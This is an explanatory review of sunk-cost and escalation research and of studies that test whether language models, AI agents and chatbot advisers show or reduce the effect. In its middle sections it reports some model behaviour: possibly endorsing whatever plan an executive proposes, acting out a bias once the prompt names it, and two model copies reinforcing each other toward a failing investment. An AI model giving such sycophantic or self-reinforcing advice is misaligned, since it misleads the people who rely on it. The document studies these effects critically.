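# Do AI advisers help or hinder people in cutting their losses?

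## What does cutting one's losses require, and why do people find it hard?

Cutting one's losses means giving up a course of action when continuing would take more money, time or effort than the results are worth. Money, time or effort that has already been spent and can't be recovered is a sunk cost. Economists teach that sunk costs should not affect what to do next, but people often let them. They sit through a bad film because they paid for the ticket, or stay in a job they dislike because they spent a year training for it.

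Some people now discuss such decisions with a language model, an AI system that is trained on text and generates replies, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A model used this way is an AI adviser, meaning any AI system that recommends or comments on a choice that a person then makes. Its advice could make people either less or more influenced by what they have already spent. To tell which, we need to know what the right choice would have been and how people choose without help. The evidence on how people choose without help comes from five decades of experiments. None of the experiments described here involved an AI adviser, so they provide only indirect evidence about AI advice.

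### The forward-looking comparison

A woman opening a café has put £40,000 into the premises and cannot get any of it back. Finishing will cost another £15,000, and because a rival has opened across the street, she expects the café to earn only £9,000 in all. If she finishes, she pays £15,000 to get £9,000, so stopping is better by £6,000. Her total loss is £40,000 if she stops and £46,000 if she finishes. Stopping would still be better by £6,000 if she had spent £4,000 so far, or £400,000.

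If she has already spent S, and finishing would cost another C and bring expected earnings of B, then finishing leaves her with B − C − S. Stopping leaves her with V − S, where V is whatever she would gain by stopping (zero so far). S appears in both, so it cancels, and finishing is better exactly when B − C is greater than V. This is the forward-looking comparison, which counts only future costs and benefits.

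If the café is instead expected to earn £25,000, finishing it will bring in £10,000 more than it costs, so she should finish, even though the project as a whole will lose £30,000. Starting it was a mistake, but that doesn't affect whether she should finish, because she can no longer choose not to start.

She needs to estimate V as carefully as the other terms. If she could sell the fittings for £12,000, then £12,000 of her £40,000 was never sunk, and stopping would leave her £2,000 better off than finishing, even with expected earnings of £25,000. V also includes any profit she could make by putting the £15,000 and her working days into something else.

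The sunk-cost effect is a measurable departure from this test in which people are more willing to continue when they have already spent more, even though future prospects are the same. Keeping those prospects the same is the hard part of testing for the effect in an experiment. Escalation of commitment, a broader term from management research, means continuing to put resources into a course of action after evidence that it is failing. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014) point out in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* that the sunk-cost effect is only one driver of escalation. A manager may also escalate because she is overconfident, or because her bonus depends on the project. The disposition effect, investors' tendency to sell holdings that have risen and keep those that have fallen, is closely related.

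Roth and his co-authors also separate two situations that earlier writers had mixed. In a utilisation decision, the person has already paid in full and only has to decide whether to use the thing, as with a theatre ticket. In a progress decision, the person must pay more or get nothing, as with the half-built café.

### The founding experiments

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked American college students to imagine running an airline company that had put $10 million into developing a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90% complete, another firm began selling a radar-proof plane that was faster and far more economical. Of 48 students, 41 said the company should spend the last 10% of the research money to finish its own plane. A separate group read that the company had spent nothing yet and that an employee had proposed putting $1 million into a radar-proof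 plane, with the same superior rival already on the market. Only 10 of 60 said the company should spend the money.

The gap is very large, but the stories differ in more than the sunk cost. The last million completes a $10 million plane in one story and pays for a whole, presumably cheaper, plane in the other. Arkes and Blumer noticed this and reran the employee's proposal with a budget of $10 million. Again, 10 of 60 students said yes. The planes were now comparable, but these students had to commit ten times as much new money as those finishing a plane. No pair of stories held both the product and the future cost constant, so some of the difference may reflect sensible reasons to finish a nearly complete project.

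Arkes and Blumer studied real behaviour at the Ohio University Theater. They randomly assigned the first 60 people who came to buy season tickets to pay the normal $15, $2 less, or $7 less. After dropping six people who had bought as couples, they counted colour-coded ticket stubs for the other 54. Over the first five plays, the full-price group used an average of 4.11 tickets each, compared with 3.32 for the small-discount group and 3.29 for the large-discount group. The groups did not differ significantly over the last five plays.

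The evidence for this result is weaker than its fame suggests. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and the differences were significant only on a one-tailed test. A $7 discount also lowered attendance no more than a $2 discount did, which is odd if the size of the sunk cost matters. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025), in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, add that a higher price may have led buyers to expect better plays. The ticket seller described the discounts as a promotion, which weakens that objection but doesn't remove it.

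One of Arkes and Blumer's own variations supports the same conclusion. They asked 61 students to imagine they had bought two ski trips for the same weekend, one for $100 and one for $50, and expected to enjoy the $50 trip more, but 33 (54%) still chose the $100 trip. Another 86 students read that they had won a choice between the two trips in a radio contest, and 44 (51%) chose the $100 trip. Since the preference was about as common when no money had been spent, past spending cannot explain it.

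Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, which began research on escalation, tested how responsibility for an earlier decision affects a later one. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) describes the design and adapts it for a language model. Staw's participants were business students playing a financial executive at a company with falling profits. Some studied the company's accounts and gave $10 million of research money to one of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products. To make them feel responsible, Staw had them write their names on each page of the case materials. They then learned that their division had done well or badly over the next five years, and they divided a further $20 million between the two divisions. Other participants inherited the first decision from a predecessor and made only the second.

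People put the most money into the previously funded division when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly. In a follow-up by Staw and Fox with 96 business students, those responsible for a disappointing first investment gave that division about $13 million of the $20 million, while those who had inherited the investment gave about $9.4 million.

Staw varied who had made the choice and how it had turned out, but the company had already spent the same $10 million in every condition. His result is therefore evidence that people defend their own decisions. It does not show that people spend more when more has already been spent.

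### What keeps people going

Arkes and Blumer's explanation was that people do not want to appear wasteful. In their neatest test of this, students imagined buying a television dinner on sale for $3, then inviting a friend and having to pay $5 for a second, identical one. The friend cancels after both dinners are heated, so the student must eat one and throw the other away. Most students (66 of 89) had no preference, but 21 chose the $5 dinner and only 2 chose the $3 dinner. Because the dinners are the same, neither quality nor future cost can explain the difference.

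The same motive can stop people from spending when they should. In another story, the owner of a printing company has just paid $200,000 for a new press when a bankrupt competitor offers a much better one for $10,000. Of 81 students, 43 would buy it. In a version where the owner had spent the $200,000 on delivery trucks instead, 49 of 64 would buy it, although the press offered the same proportional improvement. Those who declined gave reasons such as already having a good press that had cost a lot.

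Another explanation comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 account of risky choice, in which each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before. The economist Richard Thaler used this to explain why someone who has paid for a football ticket will go to the game in a blizzard when someone with a free ticket stays at home. As a made-up example, suppose a loss hurts by the square root of its size in dollars, the blizzard is as bad as losing $9, and the game gives 3 units of pleasure. For a fan with a free ticket, the blizzard hurts by 3, so he is indifferent between going and staying. A fan who paid $12 feels a loss of about 3.5 even if he stays at home. If he goes, he lumps the ticket and the blizzard together as a loss of $21, which hurts by about 4.6. The blizzard therefore adds only about 1.1 to the hurt, less than the pleasure he gets from the game, so he goes.

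People also seem to grow more hopeful about what they have paid for. Arkes and Blumer asked further groups to estimate the chance that the radar-proof plane would be a financial success. Those finishing it gave an average of 41 out of 100, and those considering whether to start gave 34. The experiment could not show whether optimism leads people to continue or deciding to continue makes them optimistic. If the decision comes first, an adviser who corrects the forecast would be removing only an excuse for continuing, not the cause.

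Sleesman and colleagues statistically pooled earlier studies of these causes in a 2012 meta-analysis. People escalated more when they were responsible for the original decision and when failure threatened their self-image, which suggests self-justification. They also escalated more when the project was close to completion. Positive framing of the information went with less escalation, which fits the idea that a sense of loss drives people to continue. Information about opportunity costs, meaning what else the same resources could achieve, also went with less escalation. People with more experience and expertise escalated more.

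Knowing that sunk costs should be ignored does not protect people much either. Arkes and Blumer had an economics professor give the ski-trip question in class to 61 students who had studied sunk costs that semester. Twenty chose the more expensive trip, compared with 22 of 61 psychology students who had never taken economics. The ski trip is a doubtful measure, as the radio-contest version shows, but Roth and colleagues also found no significant reduction in the sunk-cost effect among people familiar with economic reasoning. The individual studies they reviewed disagree, and in one, accountants and MBA students made better decisions about a real-estate project than psychology students did. Still, an adviser that only states the rule about sunk costs may change little.

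### How secure the effect is

The sunk-cost effect is strong in hypothetical stories. Roth and colleagues pooled 100 samples from research published between 1976 and 2013 and found an average effect of 0.50 standard deviations. On the usual assumptions, this means the typical person with a high sunk cost is more inclined to continue than about 69% of people with a low one or none. The average was 0.58 for utilisation decisions and 0.44 for progress decisions, a difference that chance could explain. Results varied far more between studies than sampling error would explain. Most of the studies asked people what they would do in an imagined situation, but this doesn't by itself show that the average is inflated. Among progress decisions, the minority of studies that used other methods found larger effects.

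Staw's finding has replicated less consistently. Singer and Singer (1986) repeated the condition in which escalation should be greatest, where participants have high responsibility and receive bad news, and found none. Some participants cut the money for the division they had chosen, and the rest split the funds about evenly. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw's results. That replication was preregistered, meaning the researchers fixed their plan in advance.

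Evidence from real behaviour is weaker and more mixed. Field experiments that varied what people paid for water purifier in Zambia, for mosquito nets and for extra tutorials found no sign that paying more made people use them more. A study of school uniforms in Ecuador did find higher attendance where families had to pay. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suspected that the experiments found no effect because they had varied the size of a discount, and people who feel they got a bargain have no loss to make up for. In their model, a price changes behaviour only when it leaves buyers worse off than they expected to be.

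They therefore tested prices on both sides of that line in an online experiment. The 1,806 participants used money from an earlier task to buy entry to a paid job, counting zeros in strings of digits. They knew beforehand that the price would be $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50, so the price they got gave them no information about the job. Paying $2 more made them work 1.1 minutes longer, against an average of about 14 minutes. That effect is 0.09 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the average in Roth's pool, and its statistical significance was borderline.

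Their other experiment used a browser extension to let viewers skip the advertisement before a YouTube video immediately, after 5 seconds, or after 10 seconds. Across 11,328 videos, the change had no significant overall effect on how long people watched. The 10-second wait raised the share of viewers who left before the video began by 5.2 percentage points compared with no wait. This is a fairly weak test of sunk costs, since the longest condition added only about seven seconds of advertising compared with the shortest.

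Effort already spent may influence people more than money already spent. Earlier studies of mental effort gave inconsistent results, and one well-known finding failed in a series of direct replications. In *Throwing good effort after bad* (2026), Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues argued that the earlier studies had looked only at utilisation decisions, and that past effort should matter more when stopping means getting nothing. Their participants, 36 in a laboratory and 89 online, chose whether to do hard mental arithmetic to advance a "project" with a 40%, 50% or 60% chance of paying out. Some projects needed only one problem, while others turned out to need a second, and participants saw the new odds and difficulty before deciding whether to continue. In both experiments, people were considerably more willing to do a problem when they had already done one for the same project than when they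 were starting a new one. When the next problem was hard, they were also more likely to continue after a hard first problem than after an easier one.

Participants reached the later choice only if they agreed to the earlier one, so the later choices come disproportionately from moments when they were willing to work anyway. This bias affects the comparison between hard and easier first problems less, but doesn't disappear.

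The evidence suggests that the sunk-cost effect exists, that its size depends heavily on the setting, and that the stories that made it famous overstate how much it matters to have merely paid a higher price. An adviser who treats every mention of past spending as a sign of this effect will often be wrong about the person they are advising.

### When past spending should count

Past spending can also matter for good reasons, each of which works by changing one of the forward-looking terms.

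Past spending can help predict future costs and benefits. Suppose the café owner's builder quoted £30,000 for work that ended up costing £40,000. His £15,000 quote for the rest is then probably too low as well, and the same proportional overrun would raise it to £20,000. With expected earnings of £18,000, the owner would gain £3,000 by finishing at the quoted price but lose £2,000 with the overrun, so it would be a mistake to ignore the builder's record. Past experience can also be a reason to continue, as when two years of practice have shown a musician that she is still improving.

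Past spending may have created obligations. If the owner must pay £7,000 to break her lease, and would avoid the charge by opening, then V is −£7,000. Finishing the café that will earn £9,000 loses £6,000, which is £1,000 better than stopping. Stopping can also damage a reputation. A builder who walks away from a half-finished house may lose future customers, and that future loss is relevant to his decision even though the money is already spent.

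Past spending lowers the cost of finishing. A café that needed £55,000 at the start needs only £15,000 now, so finishing it can be worthwhile even if it wasn't at the original price. Projects with more money sunk into them also tend to be closer to completion, so an observer can easily mistake a sound reason to finish for the sunk cost fallacy.

Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France kept funding after it no longer made commercial sense, is the textbook example of throwing good money after bad. But political and legal ties made it hard for either government to pull out, and the essay *sunk cost* notes that the politicians and bureaucrats involved had their own interests at stake. A choice can benefit the person who makes it and still be bad for whoever pays, so an adviser has to ask whose costs and benefits count before it can say that anyone is reasoning badly.

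### Stopping too soon

The opposite error is premature exit, which means giving up something whose future benefits exceed its future costs. People may make this error in practice. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite experiments by Negrini and co-authors (2022) whose results suggest that a higher upfront cost leads to less commitment afterwards, the reverse of the sunk-cost effect. Someone who is sick of a project or ashamed of it may also overrate the relief of being rid of it.

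Advisers therefore can't be judged by how often people quit after consulting them. An adviser that told every café owner to stop would save the owner with expected earnings of £9,000 a further £6,000, but it would cost the owner with expected earnings of £25,000 the £10,000 she would have gained by finishing. Together, the two would be £4,000 worse off. An adviser helps if it moves people toward the better option, so causing someone to quit too early also counts as harm, as does causing someone to continue pointlessly. An experiment can apply this standard only if it establishes which option was better for its participants, because a rise in the number who stopped could be either a benefit or a harm.

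## Do language models themselves give weight to sunk costs?

When a prompt makes clear that continuing is not worthwhile, language models mostly choose to stop, however much money has already gone into the project. But researchers have also got models to stick with failing plans by having two copies of a model decide together, by giving a model a persona whose career depended on the project, or by filling an AI agent's record with fruitless searches. It is less clear whether past costs were the reason in any of these cases.

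All of this is indirect evidence about advice, because the researchers measured what models chose and no person had to act on the answers. A model that ignores sunk costs in its own decisions could still go along with a user who doesn't want to stop.

### Turning a human experiment into a prompt

To test a model, researchers rewrite the story from a human experiment as a prompt and ask the model to pick an option or divide a sum of money. They write another version that differs in one detail, such as whether the company has already spent anything. They send each version hundreds of times because models generate words partly at random, so the answers can vary. But 500 answers to one prompt are more like one person answering 500 times than 500 people answering once. They measure the model's response to that story precisely, but give little information about how it would respond to another.

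Models are also trained on text that describes the famous sunk-cost experiments, often with an explanation of the mistake. A model may get the textbook case right because the answer was in its training data, and then fail on a new case with the same structure.

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev 1.13.0, which the company TypeSafe built to choose between listed options and attach a probability to each, instead of writing text. The researchers asked Jev which was more probable, that a person had a certain job or that the person had that job and also belonged to an activist group. The combination can never be more probable than the job alone. Jev chose correctly in all 500 responses to the classic version of the question and wrongly in all 500 responses to an edited version. Across 30 further versions, it was wrong 54% of the time. Jev's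 success on the classic version was clearly a poor guide to its performance on the others, though this doesn't prove that it had memorised the classic question.

Knowing the experiment can also lead a model to reproduce the human mistake. To separate these possibilities, Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, sometimes named the experiment in the prompt and sometimes replaced the textbook content with invented content. One experiment was Solomon Asch's conformity study, in which a participant hears a group give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt didn't name the experiment. When the prompt named it, the model followed the group in 83% of trials with the textbook lines. Bose also named the experiment to Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and gave it an agreeable persona. That model followed the group in 46%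 of trials with the textbook lines, but in only 4% when invented strings of symbols replaced them.

A model's answer to the textbook sunk-cost story is therefore hard to interpret, whether or not it gives weight to the sunk cost. New stories are more informative. Bose included some, as did Imperatrice and colleagues.

### Stories in which the money is already gone

Bose asked gpt-oss-120B whether to continue a project, with or without a sentence about money already invested in it. The twelve conditions varied whether the prompt named the sunk-cost effect, whether the story was a textbook one or an invented one, and whether the model had an agreeable persona, a disagreeable one or none. The sentence about past spending made no difference to how often the model chose to continue in nine conditions, and a difference of less than two percentage points in the other three. Bose puts the human effect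 at about 35 points. The result was the same for invented stories, so memorisation can't easily explain it.

However, the stories also state that continuing has poor prospects and that abandoning the project is more cost-effective, so the model only had to repeat that conclusion. People often continue despite clear warnings, as most of Arkes and Blumer's students did with the inferior plane, so the model seems to differ from people here. But people making real decisions rarely have the comparison done for them. The café owner, for example, has only a builder's quote and a guess about how many customers the rival will take.

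A close decision would make a more sensitive test. Suppose finishing the café costs £15,000 and should bring in £15,500. A researcher could compare the model's answers when the owner has already spent £4,000 and when she has spent £400,000, and even a slight sunk-cost effect might change the decision. Bose's stories also leave out projects that are worth finishing, so a model that always chose to stop would have shown no sunk-cost effect and looked perfectly rational.

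The probabilities that Jev returns can show a sunk-cost effect even when its choices don't change. Imperatrice and colleagues collected 2,000 sunk-cost responses from it in September and October 2026. They used Arkes and Blumer's investment story and an edited version, each with and without earlier spending, and reversed the order of the answers in half the trials. Jev rejected the investment every time. But in the original story, earlier spending raised the average probability it gave to investing from 1.0% to between 5.9% and 7.1%, depending on the order of the answers. In the edited story, the probability rose from 0.0% to between 9.2% and 9.4%.

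These increases of about 5 to 9 percentage points look small partly because the starting probabilities were close to zero. In the original story, the odds of investing became six to eight times higher. If the odds rose as much for a project on which Jev was evenly split, the probability of investing would jump from 50% to more than 85%. The experiment included no such project, so this possibility still needs testing. Imperatrice and colleagues also note that software that acts only when a probability passes a threshold may behave differently even though the model's preferred answer hasn't changed.

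There are two reasons for caution about the Jev result. Some of the rise in the original version may reflect sensible reasons to finish a nearly complete project, a weakness inherited from Arkes and Blumer's stories. Also, a model that TypeSafe trained to pick from a list may not behave like a chatbot that reasons in prose before it answers.

Other studies are similarly divided. According to Bose, Pagliaro (2026) tested eight models and found weak to negligible sunk-cost effects in all of them. Imperatrice and colleagues report that He and Liu (2025) also found little sensitivity to sunk costs, but that Chen and co-authors (2026) did find sunk-cost effects, which varied in strength and even direction between models and conditions. Differences in prompt wording may explain some of the disagreement. Bose reports that, for most of the eleven biases Pagliaro measured, differences in wording added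 more uncertainty than random variation between answers did.

Models can produce sunk-cost reasoning. *Heuristics and Biases in AI Decision-Making* (2024) describes an experiment in which models chose whether to stay at a casino table where they had lost money or move to another. In one example, Llama 3.1 chose to stay, writing "I have already invested $500 in chips" and adding that another table might have worse rules. The example doesn't show how often the model reasoned this way. The question is also a poor test, because both options mean continuing to gamble. Another answer listed under the same experiment calculates the value of a coin flip, which has nothing to do with choosing a table.

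### Whether the model made the first decision

Barkett and colleagues ran Staw's two-division investment experiment 2,000 times on o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. The model made the first $10 million decision itself in half the runs and inherited it in the other half. It then divided a further $20 million between the two divisions.

The amount o4-mini gave a division depended strongly on the division's results and hardly at all on who had chosen it. When the first investment had gone well, the model gave the division about $14 million, whether it had made the choice itself or inherited it. When the first investment had gone badly, the model gave an average of $4.65 million if it had made the choice and $5.18 million if it had inherited it. Staw's students did the opposite, giving a failing division more if they had chosen it themselves.

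Barkett and colleagues changed Staw's procedure in a way that may explain the small remaining difference. Instead of using signed case materials, as Staw did, they told the model that made the original choice that senior managers were watching its performance and that its job depended on sound judgment. They did not warn the model that inherited the decision. A threat of dismissal might make anyone more careful with a failing division, which would hide any tendency to defend the original choice.

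Barkett and colleagues call the model's behaviour "rational divestment". That description fits if poor past results predict poor returns on further investment. But a division that fell behind because it lacked research money might gain more from new funding than a stronger division would. The model followed recent performance, which is not always the same as comparing future costs and benefits. Like Staw's experiment, this one never varied how much the company had already spent.

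Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, a much broader survey that tested 20 models on 30 biases using 30,000 short management problems generated from templates. In the test of escalation, the model reads about a past decision and evidence that it was a mistake, then rates how strongly it intends to change course. One version attributes the decision to the model and the other to somebody else. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no difference and positive scores match the human bias, GPT-4o scored 0.12, which indicates a slight tendency to stick with decisions described as its own.

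*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) wrongly says that Malberg and colleagues found models recommending that failing projects continue when sunk costs came up, even when the expected value favoured abandoning them. Malberg and colleagues' escalation test varies who made a decision, not how much anyone has spent, and it involves no calculation of expected value. *CogBias* also lists sunk cost among the 30 biases in their benchmark, but it isn't one of them. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on the benchmark and reported an average over many kinds of judgment bias, so their own experiments don't show how models treat sunk costs either.

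The benchmark's closest test to one for sunk costs measures mental accounting, the habit of treating money differently depending on its intended purpose. In one version, an investment is lost beyond recovery and the model decides whether to make it again. In the other, the same amount is lost in an unrelated way and the model decides whether to go ahead with the investment. The future costs and benefits are the same, so the answers should match. GPT-4o scored 0.74, a large difference. The test copies an experiment in which people who had lost a theatre ticket were less willing to buy another than people who had lost the same amount in cash. If GPT-4o followed that pattern, the past loss discouraged it from spending again. That would be the reverse of the sunk-cost effect, and it could lead to quitting too early.

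More recent models may lean against their own earlier decisions. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, five escalation problems from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark. All seven were more willing to reverse their own decisions than someone else's, which is the opposite of the human tendency and matches the earlier result for o4-mini. Five problems are too few for a statistically firm result. If the result holds, it is still a bias, because the evidence against a decision is equally strong whoever made it.

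Kraishan also tested whether models become less biased when they reason for longer before answering, and found no reliable improvement across escalation and five other biases. However, the models did less extra reasoning than the experiment's settings suggest. With a limit of 8,192 tokens (the small chunks of text that models process), Claude Haiku 4.5 used about 620 on average. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every limit above zero. The result is therefore little evidence of how thousands of tokens of reasoning would affect either model.

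### The model as an executive's adviser

Barkett and colleagues came closest to testing an AI adviser when they cast o4-mini as a financial consultant. In their scenario, a vice-president had put $10 million into one of two divisions without consulting the model. Five years later, the vice-president asked for the model's opinion on a plan to invest the next $20 million in either the same division or the other one. The researchers ran each combination of plan and past results 500 times and recorded how often the model "supported escalation".

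| Results of the first investment | The vice-president's plan | "Support for escalation" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Reinvest in the same division | 5.6% |
| Good | Shift to the other division | 85.8% |
| Bad | Reinvest in the same division | 0% |
| Bad | Shift to the other division | 12.6% |

In the main result, the model never backed the plan to reinvest after a failure. But the measure is hard to interpret, because "support for escalation" is highest when the vice-president proposes the shift, the plan that Barkett and colleagues call rational.

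The measure may record agreement with whatever the vice-president proposed. If so, o4-mini approved of leaving a successful division 86% of the time but a failing one only 13% of the time. That would be very bad advice, and it would contradict the model's own choices as an investor, when it gave successful divisions most of the money.

Alternatively, the measure could record how often the model favoured the division that had received the first investment. The 85.8% would then make sense, because the model would be objecting to a plan to leave a successful division. But the model would also have favoured that division only 5.6% of the time when the vice-president wanted to reinvest in it, which would mean it opposed the vice-president almost regardless of the facts.

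On both interpretations, the result of 0 in 500 means that the model never supported reinvesting in the failing division. But it supported reinvestment only 5.6% of the time when the division was doing well, so its refusals don't show that it recognised a losing project. Perhaps it disliked any plan that favoured a single division, since as an investor it usually split the money. Whatever the reason, an adviser that rejects good and bad projects alike would protect some people from wasted spending but push others to quit too early.

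### Two models deciding together

Barkett and colleagues also had two copies of o4-mini discuss the investment in 500 runs. In every run, the first investment had gone badly, and the prompts made the decision-maker responsible for it. The copies exchanged three rounds of messages before settling on how to divide the money. In 249 runs, one copy was a vice-president with sole power to decide and the other was an assistant who could only advise. These pairs escalated in 115 runs (46.2%). In the other 251 runs, the copies were equals who had to decide jointly, and they escalated in all but two (99.2%).

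The figures for how much money the pairs allocated contain an error. Barkett and colleagues report that the average share going to the consumer products division was 0.462 with one decision-maker, 0.992 with two equals, and 0.487 overall. The two groups were almost equal in size, so the overall average should be about 0.73. The group averages are also identical to the escalation rates, which suggests that someone copied them into the wrong column. The paper's statistical test does match the counts of 115 and 249, so the escalation rates are probably what the researchers recorded. We don't know how much money the pairs put into the failing division.

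Even with correct averages, it would be hard to tell why the pairs behaved so differently from a single model. When o4-mini worked alone and was responsible for a failed investment, it never gave the failing division more than $8 million of the $20 million. If escalation means giving that division most of the money, even the pairs with one decision-maker escalated far more often than the lone model. Discussion may have caused the difference, as Barkett and colleagues suggest, with each copy reinforcing the other's case for staying with the division. But the experiment didn't test a single model on the same prompts, so differences in the prompts could also be responsible.

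If discussion is the cause, the finding would matter to anyone who uses several AI agents to check each other's recommendations. Two copies of the same model are not independent advisers, so their agreement adds little evidence that a project is worth continuing. The experiment used one small model from 2025 and one investment story, so its results may not apply to newer systems or pairs of different models.

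### A persona with a stake in the project

Barkett and colleagues saw the largest allocations to a failing division when they gave o4-mini a detailed personal history. In 2,000 runs, the model played a vice-president of finance who had championed one division for more than two decades. That division was declining while another was gaining momentum. The vice-president held stock options that depended on the declining division, had a job and reputation at risk, was going through a divorce and had a child's college tuition to pay. The model gave the declining division an average of 68.95% of a $50 million budget, and at least 60% in 97.45% of runs.

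Barkett and colleagues compared this average with an even split, but a model without the persona wouldn't necessarily choose 50%. The study didn't include a control condition with the same divisions but without the life story, so we can't tell how much the persona mattered. For a rough comparison, o4-mini gave 23% to the failing division when it was a responsible investor in the other experiment. The gap is large enough that the persona probably had some effect, but the budgets and company descriptions also differed.

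The persona's choice is also doubtful evidence of a sunk-cost effect. Someone whose stock options depend on a division stands to gain in future from putting money into it, even if the company would do better to spend the money elsewhere. The officials who kept Concorde going may have been in a similar position. A researcher could separate the motives by keeping the two decades of loyalty and removing the options, or by tying the options to the growing division. The prompt also asked the model to weigh the decision as a leader confronting sunk costs, and Bose's results on conformity show that naming an effect can be enough to make a model act it out.

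The 2,000 runs also contain less information than one would expect from that many. The 25th percentile and the median allocation were both 64.61%, and the 75th percentile and the maximum were both 83.60%. So at least half the answers were one of these two numbers, each repeated hundreds of times. The paper's tiny margins of error are calculated as if every repetition were new evidence.

The experiment does show that the same model can quickly abandon a failing division in one prompt and back one heavily in another. People who ask a chatbot for advice often describe their own careers, debts and families. But advising such a person is a different task from playing one, and the experiment tested only the role-play.

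### Fruitless work in an agent's record

Xiao and Yu (2026) tested the newest models of any of these studies in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*. They studied effort instead of money, using agents, models that act by using tools. Each agent had to answer a question by searching a small collection of documents about invented people and organisations. One question asked which organisation the curator of the fictional Norwick Trials had founded. Searching for the curator's delegation led to the answer in four steps, while searching for the organising committee never led to it.

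Before an agent started, Xiao and Yu added ten made-up searches along the useless route to its record, as if it had already run them. For comparison, they used a record of ten searches through irrelevant documents, with the same format and nearly the same length. The agent could then search or open documents up to 12 times. Xiao and Yu counted it as switching strategy if at least one of its searches returned mostly documents from the productive route.

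The dead-end record reduced switching in eight of the nine models tested. The drop was 15 percentage points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 8 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. MiniMax M2.5 showed no drop. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next was by far the worst affected, switching in 87% of runs with the irrelevant record but only 23.5% with the dead-end one. The other eight models always switched after the irrelevant record, so even Opus 5 still left the useless route in about 85% of runs with the dead-end record.

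The comparison rules out the length of the record as the explanation, and the other route led to the answer, so switching was clearly the right choice. The result is therefore better evidence of persistence in a failing course than most of the investment stories. But the agents may not have been reacting to lost effort. After the made-up searches, the prompt read "Continue your investigation from where you left off", which in the dead-end condition amounts to telling the agent to keep going the wrong way. The agents also hadn't done those searches. In an exploratory version, Xiao and Yu rigged the early search results so that agents reached the dead end through their own searches. Many of those runs ended before the agent got an ordinary set of results, but the agents that did get one generally switched.

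To test whether it mattered whose work it was, Xiao and Yu also gave agents identical notes on the dead-end searches, describing them either as the agent's own work or as a previous assistant's. They detected no difference in any model, so they saw no sign of the tendency to defend one's own decisions that Staw found in people. A simpler explanation is that the names and search terms already in the record shape what the model searches for next. If so, a long conversation about how to rescue a failing business could have a similar effect, filling the record with rescue plans and making the model less likely to bring up closing. Xiao and Yu's agents worked from search records without a user, so this remains untested.

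## Does access to an AI adviser shrink the sunk-cost effect?

The Behavioural Insights Team, a research consultancy, tested this directly in August 2025. Its *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports that people were less influenced by money already spent when they had to consult a chatbot that could recommend an option. A version that only asked questions did not reduce the number of people who chose the worse option.

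This appears to be the only published experiment that randomly varied people's access to an AI adviser and measured the sunk-cost effect. Marx, Ampel and Lazarine (2021), in *The Role of AI Agents for De-Escalating Commitment in Digital Innovation Projects*, proposed an experiment on whether an AI decision aid reduces escalation, but published only the design. A registered trial, *Can Generative AI help Investors Avoid the Disposition Effect?*, randomly assigns help from ChatGPT but measures the disposition effect instead.

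### The hotel and the library

Participants imagined that they ran a local club as volunteers and had used club funds to book a hotel conference room for its annual meeting. The local library then offered its new meeting space for free. The space had better facilities and more convenient parking than the hotel, and both rooms were big enough and took the same time to set up. Participants chose where to hold the meeting.

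Half the participants read that they had already paid the hotel a non-refundable $300. The other half read that they had paid a non-refundable $30 deposit and would owe another $270 on the day. British participants saw the same figures in pounds. The library was better and cost nothing, so it was the right choice in both versions if only future costs and benefits counted.

BIT also randomly assigned participants to one of four levels of AI help. The control group had none, while the other three groups could talk to "Pip", a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Pip's instructions included the full text of the question.

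- The optional group could click to chat with Pip or answer without it.
- The "Shown" group had to send Pip at least one message before answering.
- The "Reflective" group also had to send a message, but BIT told this version of Pip to ask questions that would help people think, and not to give answers.

The summary in BIT's slides says that participants in the Shown group saw AI advice by default, but the methods slide says that they had to send a message first. BIT's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025), which covers the same experiment, says that the message box already contained "Can you help me with this question?" Participants could send that unchanged, so getting advice took one click and a wait of up to ten seconds.

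The final sample was 3,793 adults from the UK and the US. The table gives the approximate share who chose the hotel, estimated from a regression that adjusts for age, income and other characteristics. The gaps come from the unrounded shares.

| Access to Pip | Chose hotel, $30 paid | Chose hotel, $300 paid | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 52% | 29 |
| Optional | 24% | 47% | 23 |
| Required (Shown) | 16% | 32% | 16 |
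| Required, questions only (Reflective) | 30% | 53% | 24 |

Having to consult Pip cut the gap by 13 points. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be from about 5 to 21 points. The smaller reductions in the optional and Reflective groups were not statistically significant at the 5% level.

BIT concludes that only the Shown group became less biased, but the evidence that this group differed from the other two AI groups is weak. The Shown group's gap was just 6 or 7 points smaller than theirs, and a rough calculation from BIT's standard errors suggests that chance could explain a difference of that size. Some people in the optional group may also never have opened the chat, so that group's result measures the effect of offering advice, not of receiving it.

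### Smaller gaps and better choices

The gap can shrink while people's choices get worse. A chatbot that persuaded everyone to choose the worse room, at the hotel, would reduce the gap to zero. In the Reflective group, the gap fell from 29 points to 24 because the share choosing the hotel after paying $30 rose from 23% to 30%, while the share choosing it after paying $300 hardly changed. More people in the $30 version therefore chose to pay $270 for the worse room.

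By contrast, in both versions, fewer people in the Shown group chose the hotel. With $300 already paid, 32% chose it, compared with 53% in the Reflective group. This difference is much clearer evidence that the two kinds of advice had different effects.

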